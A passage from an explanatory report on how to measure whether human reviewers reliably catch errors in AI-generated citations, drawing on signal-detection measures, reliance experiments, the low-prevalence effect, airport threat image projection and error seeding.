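The formula gives (0.0699 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05) = 2.8% for A, whose reversal rate before rounding is 6.99%. This matches 5 out of 176. But with 12 reversals among 176 acceptances, the 95% interval for the reversal rate runs from about 4% to 11.5%, so the share of accepted citations that are wrong could be anywhere from zero to about 9%. That range makes the formula nearly useless for one reviewer's draft, though it is useful for thousands of citations.

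### How to make a reversal mean something

Choosing the citations at random solves part of the problem, because it lets a team estimate the error rate among all the citations it accepted, which it can't do from the ones that colleagues happened to query. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the decisions in which a person agreed with the AI, to look for rubber-stamping. If a team has accepted 5,000 citations and a careful audit of a random 300 finds 9 wrong, it can estimate that about 3% of the 5,000 are wrong (95% interval 1.6 to 5.6%).

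The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided. She may accept a citation too readily if she knows that a respected colleague accepted it, or reject anything doubtful if she knows that her task is to find the colleague's mistakes. If every item in the batch is an acceptance, she can work out the first decision even when it is hidden, so the batch should include some citations that the first reviewer rejected, in the same format and under the same instructions. Including them also shows which of the first reviewer's rejections a colleague would have accepted.

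An adjudicator then has to check each reversal against the source. An accurate adjudicator would uphold about 4 of the roughly 12 reversals of A's acceptances and overturn the rest. The confirmed reversal rates would be 2.1% for A and 4.7% for B, which matches the true ratio of 2.2. Dividing the confirmed reversals by the second reviewer's detection rate of 75% also gives the number of errors each reviewer originally missed, 5 for A and 12 for B. The adjudicator should also see some citations that both reviewers accepted, without being told which they are, so that she can't assume every item is in dispute.

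Adjudication is reliable only to the extent that the adjudicators agree. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a researcher and a physician used written criteria to judge 300 overrides of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and took disagreements to a third reviewer. Their agreement was 0.93, far above the Seoul panel's. They knew that some of the doctors might be frequent overriders, but not how often any particular doctor overrode warnings, so they couldn't easily judge a doctor more harshly for a bad record. The narrower subject probably also made agreement easier.

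Reversals after new evidence also need to be compared with reversals on sound citations. Suppose reviewer A accepted 5 wrong citations, and she reverses all 5 decisions when an experimenter shows her the relevant passages. She may have understood the passages, or she may have guessed that nobody reopens a citation unless something is wrong with it. To find out, the experimenter can also show her the passages for 20 sound citations that she accepted. If she reverses only 1 of those 20 decisions, she is responding to the evidence, but if she reverses 18, she is responding to being asked.

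A reversal that follows new evidence doesn't mean the first decision was careless. If a journal retracts a paper in March, a reviewer who accepted a citation to it in February made no mistake. The record should therefore include what each reviewer could have seen at the time.

### Reopened citations are not a random sample

Most reversals in ordinary work start outside a designed audit, such as when a co-author finds a sentence odd, a reader writes in, or a cited researcher complains. Suppose that 5 of A's acceptances are wrong and colleagues eventually remove 4 of them. If they reopen only citations they are nearly certain are wrong, they might reopen 5 to remove those 4, for a reversal rate of 80%. If they reopen any citation that seems slightly doubtful, they might reopen 40 to remove the same 4, for a rate of 10%. A's work and the finished review are the same in both cases.

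This problem also arises in court cases, and *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the classic account of it. When both sides can predict the verdict, they have good reason to settle, so the cases that reach trial tend to be the uncertain ones. Priest and Klein suggested that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would therefore win about half of all trials, however strong or weak the underlying claims were.

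That prediction has held up less well than the reasoning behind it. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, separated six claims that the article could be making, and proved some and disproved others. Klerman and Lee conclude in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that most other models of litigation don't support the 50% figure. But nearly all the models, and a large body of evidence, support the basic point that trials are not a random sample of disputes. Schweizer (2016), in *Litigated Cases*, notes a result that selection is only partial under plausible conditions, which would leave some information in the outcomes. So reopened citations have some value as evidence, but interpreting them requires knowing how they came to be reopened.

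American health insurance shows how large the distortion can be. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that the government pays to cover mostly older people. The US health department's Office of Inspector General counted the plans' refusals and appeals in *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). It later had experts re-examine a random sample of 500 refusals for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022).

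| Group of refusals | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals that patients or providers appealed to the insurer, 2014–16 | Insurers overturned 75% |
| All refusals, 2014–16 | Insurers overturned 0.6% on appeal |
| Random sample of refusals to approve care in advance, June 2019 | 13% met Medicare's coverage rules |
| Random sample of refusals to pay for care already given, June 2019 | 18% met the coverage and billing rules |

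The random samples suggest that the 75% is much higher than the share of refusals that were wrong and the 0.6% much lower, although the samples cover a later period and only 15 large insurers. In 2018 insurers overturned about 0.5% of payment refusals on appeal. If 18% of the payment requests refused that year also met the rules, appeals corrected at most about one in 40 of those wrong refusals.

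Patients and providers appealed only about 1% of refusals, and 18 groups of plans that had refused a combined 2.4 million requests in 2016 received only 1,838 appeals. People who didn't appeal weren't necessarily content. Auditors cited 45% of the plan contracts they examined in 2015 for refusal letters with missing or incorrect information, which can make it harder to appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. A junior researcher may well stay quiet about a doubtful citation in a professor's draft out of the same fear.

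Not all overturned refusals were mistakes. Some insurers refused to pay for care outside their network because no referral was on file, then paid when the referral arrived. The later random sample is much more useful because the inspectors who counted the appeals didn't examine medical records, so they couldn't say how many of the original refusals had been wrong.

### Errors that surface after review

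*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies that use AI in their own research to track work after it passes review. A company would randomly select AI-generated outputs, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record what kind of human review each one received and how much AI helped with that review. It would then log any defects, their severity, and whether they were found during review, after review, or once the work was in use. For each level of severity, the company would report the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

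For citations, this would mean following a random set of accepted items and recording each error that anyone later finds, with the date. The measure is still a proposal, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. A bug in a program is fairly easy to define, but experts can disagree about whether a scientific paper has a defect, and a defect may take years to surface. The rule for wrong details in a planted-error trial would help to settle what counts as an error in a citation.

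Reversal rates are comparable only between batches of the same age. Suppose a team accepts 1,000 citations at the start of January and another 1,000 at the start of July. By the end of September, it has found 12 errors in January's batch and 5 in July's, but readers have had nine months to find errors in January's batch and only three in July's. After the first three months, the team had found 4 errors in January's batch, so the reviewers have not improved.

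A short time to discovery is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the errors were obvious and the reviewer should have caught them, or that the team has attentive readers. If the team stops checking finished reviews, it will find fewer defects even if just as many exist. Chan and colleagues add that later checks may be better at catching typical human mistakes than AI mistakes, so a comparison between human-written and AI-generated work could favour the AI.

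Overstated findings may take the longest to come to light. Thirty-seven years after the 1980 opioid letter appeared, Leung and colleagues published their count of how authors had cited it. If a team had followed a 1980s review that cited the letter, even for ten years, it might well have recorded the citation as sound.

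## Which changes help reviewers tell right from wrong, and which only make them more cautious?

A review team that wants to catch more wrong citations could warn its reviewers, highlight doubtful wording, or put the source text beside each claim. Any of these might raise the detection rate, but so would rejecting more citations overall. An intervention improves discrimination if reviewers catch more wrong citations without a matching rise in rejections of correct ones. If both rise, the intervention may only have shifted response bias, making reviewers more likely to reject any citation.

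Lowering the threshold for rejecting a citation raises both detection and false rejection, but not necessarily by the same number of percentage points. Suppose a warning raises reviewer B's detection rate from 40% to 65% and her false rejection rate from 1.1% to 5%. Detection rises by more points, but a lower threshold alone could explain both changes because her d′ is still 2.03. If her false rejection rate had stayed at 1.1%, her d′ would have risen to 2.68. There is no need to calculate d′ when detection rises and false rejection stays level or falls, because a lower threshold can't produce that result.

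Extra caution can still help when enough citations are wrong. If a miss counts as ten false rejections, B's new threshold lowers her weighted error total from 122 to 79 when 20 of 200 citations are wrong, but raises it from about 14 to 17 when only 2 are.

### A disclaimer, red highlighting and a hidden answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes to the advice that GPT-4o gives. They recruited 400 online workers, who answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. Chance decided which version of it each participant saw:

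- plain advice, with an answer and an explanation;
- the same advice with a sentence reminding the reader to verify it;
- the same advice with words in red or pink where the model had given its own wording a low probability;
- an argument for an answer that left the reader to work out which answer it supported.

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is calculated from the other two.

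| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Answer left implicit | 63% | 42% | 0.53 |

Highlighting mostly made participants more cautious. They rejected wrong advice 18 points more often, but they also rejected right advice 14 points more often. Measuring only over-reliance would have missed the second effect and made highlighting look like a success. Participants may have become more cautious because the highlights marked words to which the model assigned a low probability, and a word's probability doesn't always match whether it is true.

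Only the disclaimer improved both rates, but each percentage is based on roughly 90 decisions, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way. For their main test, Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). However, they made six such comparisons, even counting the jar task only once for each intervention, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time.

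The ratio can also rise through caution alone. Someone who follows 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.5. If she becomes stricter and follows 30% and 15%, the ratio rises to 2.0, although her d′ stays at 0.51.

The disclaimer did not clearly help participants tell good advice from bad in the jar task. When Bo and colleagues counted a participant as relying on the advice only if the estimate moved more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer raised rejection of bad advice from 39% to 47% and rejection of good advice from 20% to 26%. Participants' ability to distinguish the two, measured by d′, was almost unchanged (0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it).

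Hiding the answer in the jar task is the clearest case of a change that made people more cautious without improving their judgement. Participants had to finish the sum to learn what number the model recommended. The share who ignored bad advice entirely rose from 15% to 43%, but the share who ignored good advice entirely also rose, from 9% to 33%, and d′ went from 0.30 to 0.26. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, these participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who were shown the answer. Some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing and kept their first estimate.

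Accuracy alone would not have shown any of this. On the logic questions, participants were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it, and no intervention made a detectable difference. They could have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the model's. Confidence was no better a measure, since it rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

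Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so a reminder to verify could only make them reread the advice. The reminder might help a citation reviewer more, because she can open the source, but it might help less by the two-hundredth citation, when she has stopped noticing it.

### What a warning changes

Warnings tested at Boston University involved a task closer to citation work. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them both kinds of task. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify the AI's output on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted the AI's mathematics, and some said the time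 limit had left them less time to check.

More verification is promising because checking a source can help students tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, which general suspicion can't do. But students can verify a summary and still judge it wrongly. Without separate results for accurate and inaccurate summaries, we can't tell whether the students caught more errors or rejected more good summaries.

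Scientific American also reports an experiment at the Wharton School in which feedback on each item and cash for correct answers reduced people's deference to faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. This result covers only over-reliance. If participants also deferred less to the AI when it was right, the feedback and money may have made them warier of it without making them better judges of its answers. The magazine also describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case, promised not to do it again, and cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. Stories like this show that a warning can fail, but not how often, because lawyers who heed a warning don't appear in lists of sanctions.

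Trust scores can be misleading too. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, on a misleading AI-written article. A general warning about AI-generated information lowered people's trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Judged by trust scores alone, the warning would have seemed to work. Correcting the specific misinformation did reduce the article's influence, but only the warning and correction together removed it entirely. For citations, the equivalent correction would be to show the reviewer the passage that contradicts the claim, which is possible only after someone has found the error.

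### Explanations and sources

Explanations and sources look equally helpful unless researchers analyze right and wrong answers separately. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with responses from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Each participant saw every combination, half of which had a wrong answer.

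Explanations and sources each made participants more confident, led them to rate the response as better justified, and left them less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Their effects on reliance were different:

| | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Adding sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

People shown sources accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which is enough to show that sources helped them tell the two apart. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as they did at CSIRO. The direction of those two effects can't show whether explanations also changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

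Ding and colleagues found that citations raise trust, but readers can trust answers more on average and still make better decisions if they use the sources to reject the bad ones. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT and were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources contained helpful information.

The benefit may not carry over to citation reviewers. Kim and colleagues' participants used sources to judge an answer, whereas a citation reviewer also has to judge the source. A link to an irrelevant paper could reassure her, and a link to an obscure but sound report could make her distrust it. The benefit probably comes from having readable evidence close at hand, which a bare reference doesn't provide.

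Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The contradictions appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, but the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. The comparison also leaves out right answers. A clumsy explanation of a right answer can contradict itself too, so software that highlights contradictions might lead people to reject correct answers.

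### When more acceptance looks like better judgement

Changes other than increased caution can also be mistaken for better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was wrong on a quarter of them. Some saw only an overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

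Showing the separate verdicts reduced how often people rejected right advice, from 30.2% to 25.3%, and wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. These rates give a d′ of 0.31 without the separate verdicts and 0.30 with them, so people became more willing to agree but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Accuracy still improved. For 100 listings, the table compares the results of the group that saw only the overall verdict, the group that saw all the verdicts and written explanations, and someone who followed every piece of advice.

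| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts and explanations | Following all advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 14.1 | 16.1 | 25 |
| Right advice overridden | 24.2 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Right decisions | 61.8 | 66.9 | 75 |
| Cost, at 10 per wrong acceptance and 1 per wrong rejection | 165 | 178 | 250 |

Under-reliance, or overriding right advice, was the more frequent mistake in this study. Participants in both groups would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI, and the fuller display brought them closer to doing so. That helps a car buyer who cares equally about both mistakes. But if following wrong advice is more than about 3.6 times as bad as overriding right advice, the fuller display does more harm than good. A citation reviewer who worries mainly about errors reaching a treatment guideline would be better off with the plain verdict.

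Agreement between the two verdicts accounted for the shift. When the photographs and the technical details led to the same verdict, showing both cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing both changed almost nothing. Yet the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time in either case, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. A citation tool that shows one tick for "work exists" and another for "claim supported" could reassure reviewers in the same way, especially if one model supplies both.

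People may also find an AI easier to understand without getting better at judging it. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the example-based explanations that lowered RSR also seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. The paper describes a more hopeful theory from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that people use an explanation to check the AI when checking takes little effort and a right answer is rewarded. Five studies supported this theory. Easier checking should also help people accept good output, but the studies can't confirm that because they measured only over-reliance.

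### Where a check breaks down

A reviewer can check an AI's work and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this step by step in programming. Thirty-six people with basic Python skills or better each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail and a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

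One task was to add up a member's charges. The planted defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. To catch the defect, a participant had to think of a test like that (or read the code closely), notice that the result was wrong, and fix the code.

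Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The other 43 attempts broke down at different points:

| Where the attempt broke down | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the required tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Checks aimed at a different risk | 5 |
| A result that exposed the defect, which the participant misread | 5 |
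| Recognition of the defect, but no successful repair | 4 |

A warning that only got everyone to check something would have addressed 6 of these 43 failures, while helping people choose what to check could have addressed 28. Participants rarely sensed that anything was missing, and in 34 of the 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The tasks came in two rounds of three, each with one silent defect. After the first round, participants saw how well their solutions had done.

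| Share of silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| A check aimed at a risk in the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| A result that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognition of the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Successful repair | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked just as often in the second round, but their checks were more effective. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that participants targeted their checks and interpreted the results better. The evidence is strongest for improvements in recognising and repairing defects (p = 0.005 and p = 0.009), while the rise in well-targeted checks could be chance (p = 0.17). Among participants who saw a result that revealed the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second, so better interpretation seems to have contributed about as much as better targeting.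 Every participant received the feedback, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from practice rather than the feedback.

A visible failure may also act as a warning, though perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so this is little more than a reason to test how long warnings last.

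The main results don't include how often participants rewrote code that was already correct, so they can't fully establish that participants got better at telling right from wrong in the second round. Still, the improvement is harder to explain by suspicion alone than a rise in rejections would be, because a suspicious programmer still has to find the fault to repair it. A citation reviewer can correctly reject a wrong citation without knowing what is wrong with it.

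### The same stages for a citation

A citation reviewer goes through similar stages and can make a mistake at any of them, whether or not the citation is correct. The middle column below uses the opioid claim without its hospital setting, and the last column uses the corrected claim, which the 1980 letter supports.

| Stage | What it takes to catch the error | How a reviewer could wrongly reject the corrected claim |
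|---|---|---|
| Checking | She looks beyond the plausible reference | She rejects it because an AI wrote the draft |
| Aiming the check | She asks which patients the letter covers | She asks only whether one database lists the letter, and it doesn't |
| Obtaining revealing evidence | She finds the sentence about patients in hospital | She opens a later article about the letter instead of the letter itself |
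| Interpreting it | She notices that the claim covers patients in general | She thinks "narcotics" means something other than opioids |
| Repairing the item | She restricts the claim to hospital patients or removes it | She deletes a sound citation |

An experimenter can record most of these stages, and the log of opened sources and pages covers the early ones. When reviewers reject an item, they can name the fault and suggest new wording, which separates those who found the missing hospital setting from those who had a bad feeling about the letter. Acceptances are harder to trace, because asking for the supporting passage every time would prompt reviewers to check the source. The experimenter could instead ask about a random sample of acceptances after the batch is finished, when the answers can no longer affect the decisions.

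The stages also suggest more specific interventions than a general warning. A prompt such as "Which patients did the study include?" is meant to aim the check at the right detail. Showing the passage beside the claim supplies the evidence, and marking the words that differ should help reviewers interpret it. Each of these could also increase false rejections. A reviewer who has to answer a question about patients on every item may start to treat harmless differences as errors, such as "patients in hospital" versus "hospitalized patients". The trial should therefore include correct items reworded in this way. If a prompt raises detection of the opioid error from 40% to 70% but also raises rejection of the harmless rewordings from 5% to 19%, d′ stays at about 1.4, and the prompt has only made reviewers stricter.

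## Do results from planted errors hold for ordinary review?

Reviewer A caught 75% of the errors in a batch where one citation in ten was wrong. She probably catches a smaller share in her ordinary work, where perhaps one citation in a hundred is wrong, she isn't expecting a test, and the errors are produced by a language model rather than planted. Several features of a typical trial make professional reviewers look better than they are at work. The best studied is that errors are more common in the trial.

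### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using cluttered pictures that sometimes contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in their study missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

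Some of this is sensible behaviour. Suppose reviewer A, whose d′ is 2.32, knows what share of the citations is wrong, and a miss costs ten times as much as a false rejection. The thresholds with the lowest expected cost would give her these rates:

| Share of citations that are wrong | Detection rate, d | False rejection rate, f |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 43% |
| 10% | 89% | 13% |
| 1% | 57% | 2% |

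She reads sources equally well in all three cases. A trial with too many errors therefore overestimates both d and f, while d′ should carry over to ordinary work better than either. Past experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rare targets mainly change people's response bias, not their discrimination, and that radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices.

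The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. They added the cases so slowly that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work, while the six missed 12% in the session. The false alarm rate was 20% in routine work and 27% in the session, but that difference could be due to chance.

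These rates give a c of 0.16 in routine work and −0.28 in the session, so the radiologists were more willing to call a case suspicious when cancer was common. Their d′ was also lower in routine work (1.4, against 1.8), but with only 50 cancers, that difference could also be due to chance. The radiologists also knew the session was a study and that no patient's care depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in routine work, which would have reduced misses there. Whatever its cause, the difference between routine work and the session matters for citation trials, because most trials resemble the session.

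How often reviewers catch an error may depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as on how common errors are overall. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A draft in which 10% of the citations are wrong may cite hardly any retracted papers. If an experimenter plants equal numbers of all five kinds of error, the trial will probably overestimate how often reviewers catch the rarest kinds.

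Rarity doesn't always increase misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. The effect also seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report targets when these were rare, but only if they were told how they had done. Without feedback, people may not realise how rare the targets are. Citation reviewers seldom get formal feedback, and its absence might protect them from this effect, but a reviewer who opens sources and finds them sound week after week will probably still come to expect few errors.

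There is less evidence from documents and text. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, found that when either matches or mismatches made up only 20% of cases, people made more mistakes on the rarer kind. The researchers expect more errors at real checkpoints, where they guess fewer than 1% of people present a fake ID. In an experiment with 300 emails, attacks succeeded significantly more often when they made up 1% of the messages than at higher rates. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when told that errors were rare, though this isn't direct evidence about people. None of these experiments involved people checking citations.

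Adding reviewers may not help if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of those cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If most reviewers are likely to miss an error, a vote can overrule the one who catches it, so a team should investigate any citation that even one reviewer rejects.

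An experimenter could avoid the problem by planting errors at the natural rate, but if that rate is 1%, a set with 20 errors would need 2,000 citations, which would take 100 hours to review at three minutes each. The practical way to get a realistic rate is to spread the errors over months of ordinary work, as the mammogram study did.

### Other differences between a trial and ordinary work

Reviewers who know that someone has planted errors will probably look harder, which raises d and may raise f. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an experiment in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, although they still missed rare targets more often. In the *BMJ* trial with eight inserted errors, the groups that included reviewers unaware of the study found about as many errors as the other groups,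 which gives some reassurance. Reviewers can also consent well in advance to tests at unspecified times. The radiologists in the mammogram study had consented, and none reported recognising an inserted case.

Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, so they can bias the detection rate in either direction. Clumsy editing makes them easier to catch, while discarding every error that a pilot group caught makes them harder. Natural errors may be hard to notice because they are familiar. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a study of Danish readers, found that readers were least likely to notice the kinds of error most common in students' writing. If the same is true of citations, reviewers will overlook the slight overstatements they see in paper after paper, and a trial that plants more unusual errors will overestimate how often reviewers catch natural ones.

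Most experiments on reliance recruit novices, so their results are probably too pessimistic for professionals. For example, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But in *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of the planted errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Members of the public in the CSIRO experiment caught about 74% with the full text, at a similar false rejection rate. The tasks are too different to rank the two groups, but the gap is a reason not to predict professionals' detection rate by adding a few points to a lay rate.

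Low stakes probably bias the detection rate downwards too, since participants lose nothing by missing an error. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect, though how often a target appeared had more influence than its reward. Missed errors matter more in ordinary review, but mostly to people other than the reviewer. A reviewer who accepts the opioid claim with its hospital setting left out may never hear what happened to the patients, so reviewers may be only slightly more motivated at work than in a trial.

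Short sessions make reviewers look better. The CSIRO participants who had the full text needed about 11 minutes for their 15 answers, whereas checking 200 citations at three minutes each takes ten hours. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for common and rare targets, and attributed misses of rare targets mainly to mind wandering. Boredom has little time to set in during an 11-minute test. Long sessions may do less harm when errors are frequent, however, as the six radiologists missed only 12% of the cancers in a session of about three hours.

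### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors in routine work for more than twenty years. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of roughly 1 to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. Otherwise, the bag gets a further inspection. The system records every planted threat as caught or missed.

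Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted threat images. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between passing 79% and 85% of them.

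The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many threats they would catch. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests but caught a larger share of the planted images, so Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who scores 90% would catch 90% of real threats. They also cite an earlier study that found a modest correlation between the scores and covert test results in one dataset (0.31) and none in another. Covert tests are planted too, so even a strong correlation with them wouldn't show how many smugglers get through.

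Part of the problem is that planted errors can be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to judge a sample of planted images. The screeners found visible flaws, an unrealistic scenario or both in 34% of them. A screener can catch such an image by noticing that it looks fake, even if they are poor at finding real bombs.

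The airport records also help with deciding how many errors to plant. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. With m planted errors per person and an intraclass correlation of ρ,

reliability = mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At the airport, about 100 planted images per screener usually gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum that Buser and colleagues recommend when a low score has consequences for the individual, took 214 images on average. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.02. If citation reviewers differ more, and ρ is 0.1 as in the earlier sample-size calculations, 21 planted errors would give a reliability of 0.7 and 36 would give 0.8. A team that wants to judge individuals needs to know which case is closer to its own, because at the airport's ρ, a score based on 20 planted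 errors would mostly reflect chance.

### How many natural errors remain?

Software testers use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones are still in a program, a method called error seeding. A review team can do the same with a draft. Suppose the team plants S errors and reviewers find s of them, along with n of the N natural errors. If reviewers find both kinds equally easily, then

n/N = s/S, so N = n × S/s

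Reviewers who find 15 of 20 planted errors have a detection rate of 75% for planted errors. If they also find 6 natural errors, and detect natural errors at the same rate, the estimated total of natural errors is 6 × 20/15 = 8, so an estimated 2 remain undetected.

The estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is usually false. If reviewers catch only 40% of the natural errors, the 6 they found imply a total of 6/0.40 = 15, so 9 remain. The team could not tell from the counts that its estimate was too low, because reviewers would have found 15 planted errors and 6 natural ones whether or not the assumption held.

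Chance adds to the uncertainty. The 95% interval for 15 out of 20 runs from 53% to 89%, so between 1 and 5 natural errors could remain even if the assumption holds and the count of 6 is typical. Someone also has to confirm that the 6 rejected citations were wrong. If 3 of them were sound, the estimated total of natural errors would fall from 8 to 4.

Separate estimates for each kind of error remove some of the bias. In this example, reviewers catch nearly all the invented works but only half of the overstated findings:

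| | Invented works | Overstated findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 11 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 15 of 20 |
| Natural errors found | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated natural errors in total | 2.2 | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Estimated natural errors remaining | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Pooling all the errors gives an estimate of 2 remaining, half the figure from estimating each type of error separately. The pooled estimate is too low because most of the planted errors were invented works, which are easy to catch, while most of the natural errors were overstatements. The separate estimates still assume that planted overstatements are as noticeable as natural ones. The team can test this by auditing a random sample of the citations that reviewers accepted. For 185 accepted citations, an audit of 60 should find about 3 errors if 9 remain, and probably one or none if 2 remain. An audit that small can detect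 only a large difference in how noticeable planted and natural overstatements are.

### Planting errors all year round

A single trial shows only how reviewers did during that trial. To find out whether they are becoming less careful, a team has to keep planting errors in their ordinary work. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make inserted mammograms a routine quality check.

*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposes "mystery shopping exercises" to make sure that human reviewers' input is meaningful. It lists them as an option to consider, not as one of the ways to meet the regulator's expectations, which include logging overrides with reasons and giving reviewers a manageable caseload. In these exercises, "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally,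 that tests whether reviewers who have already disagreed stand by their decision, whereas a planted citation error tests whether they disagree in the first place.

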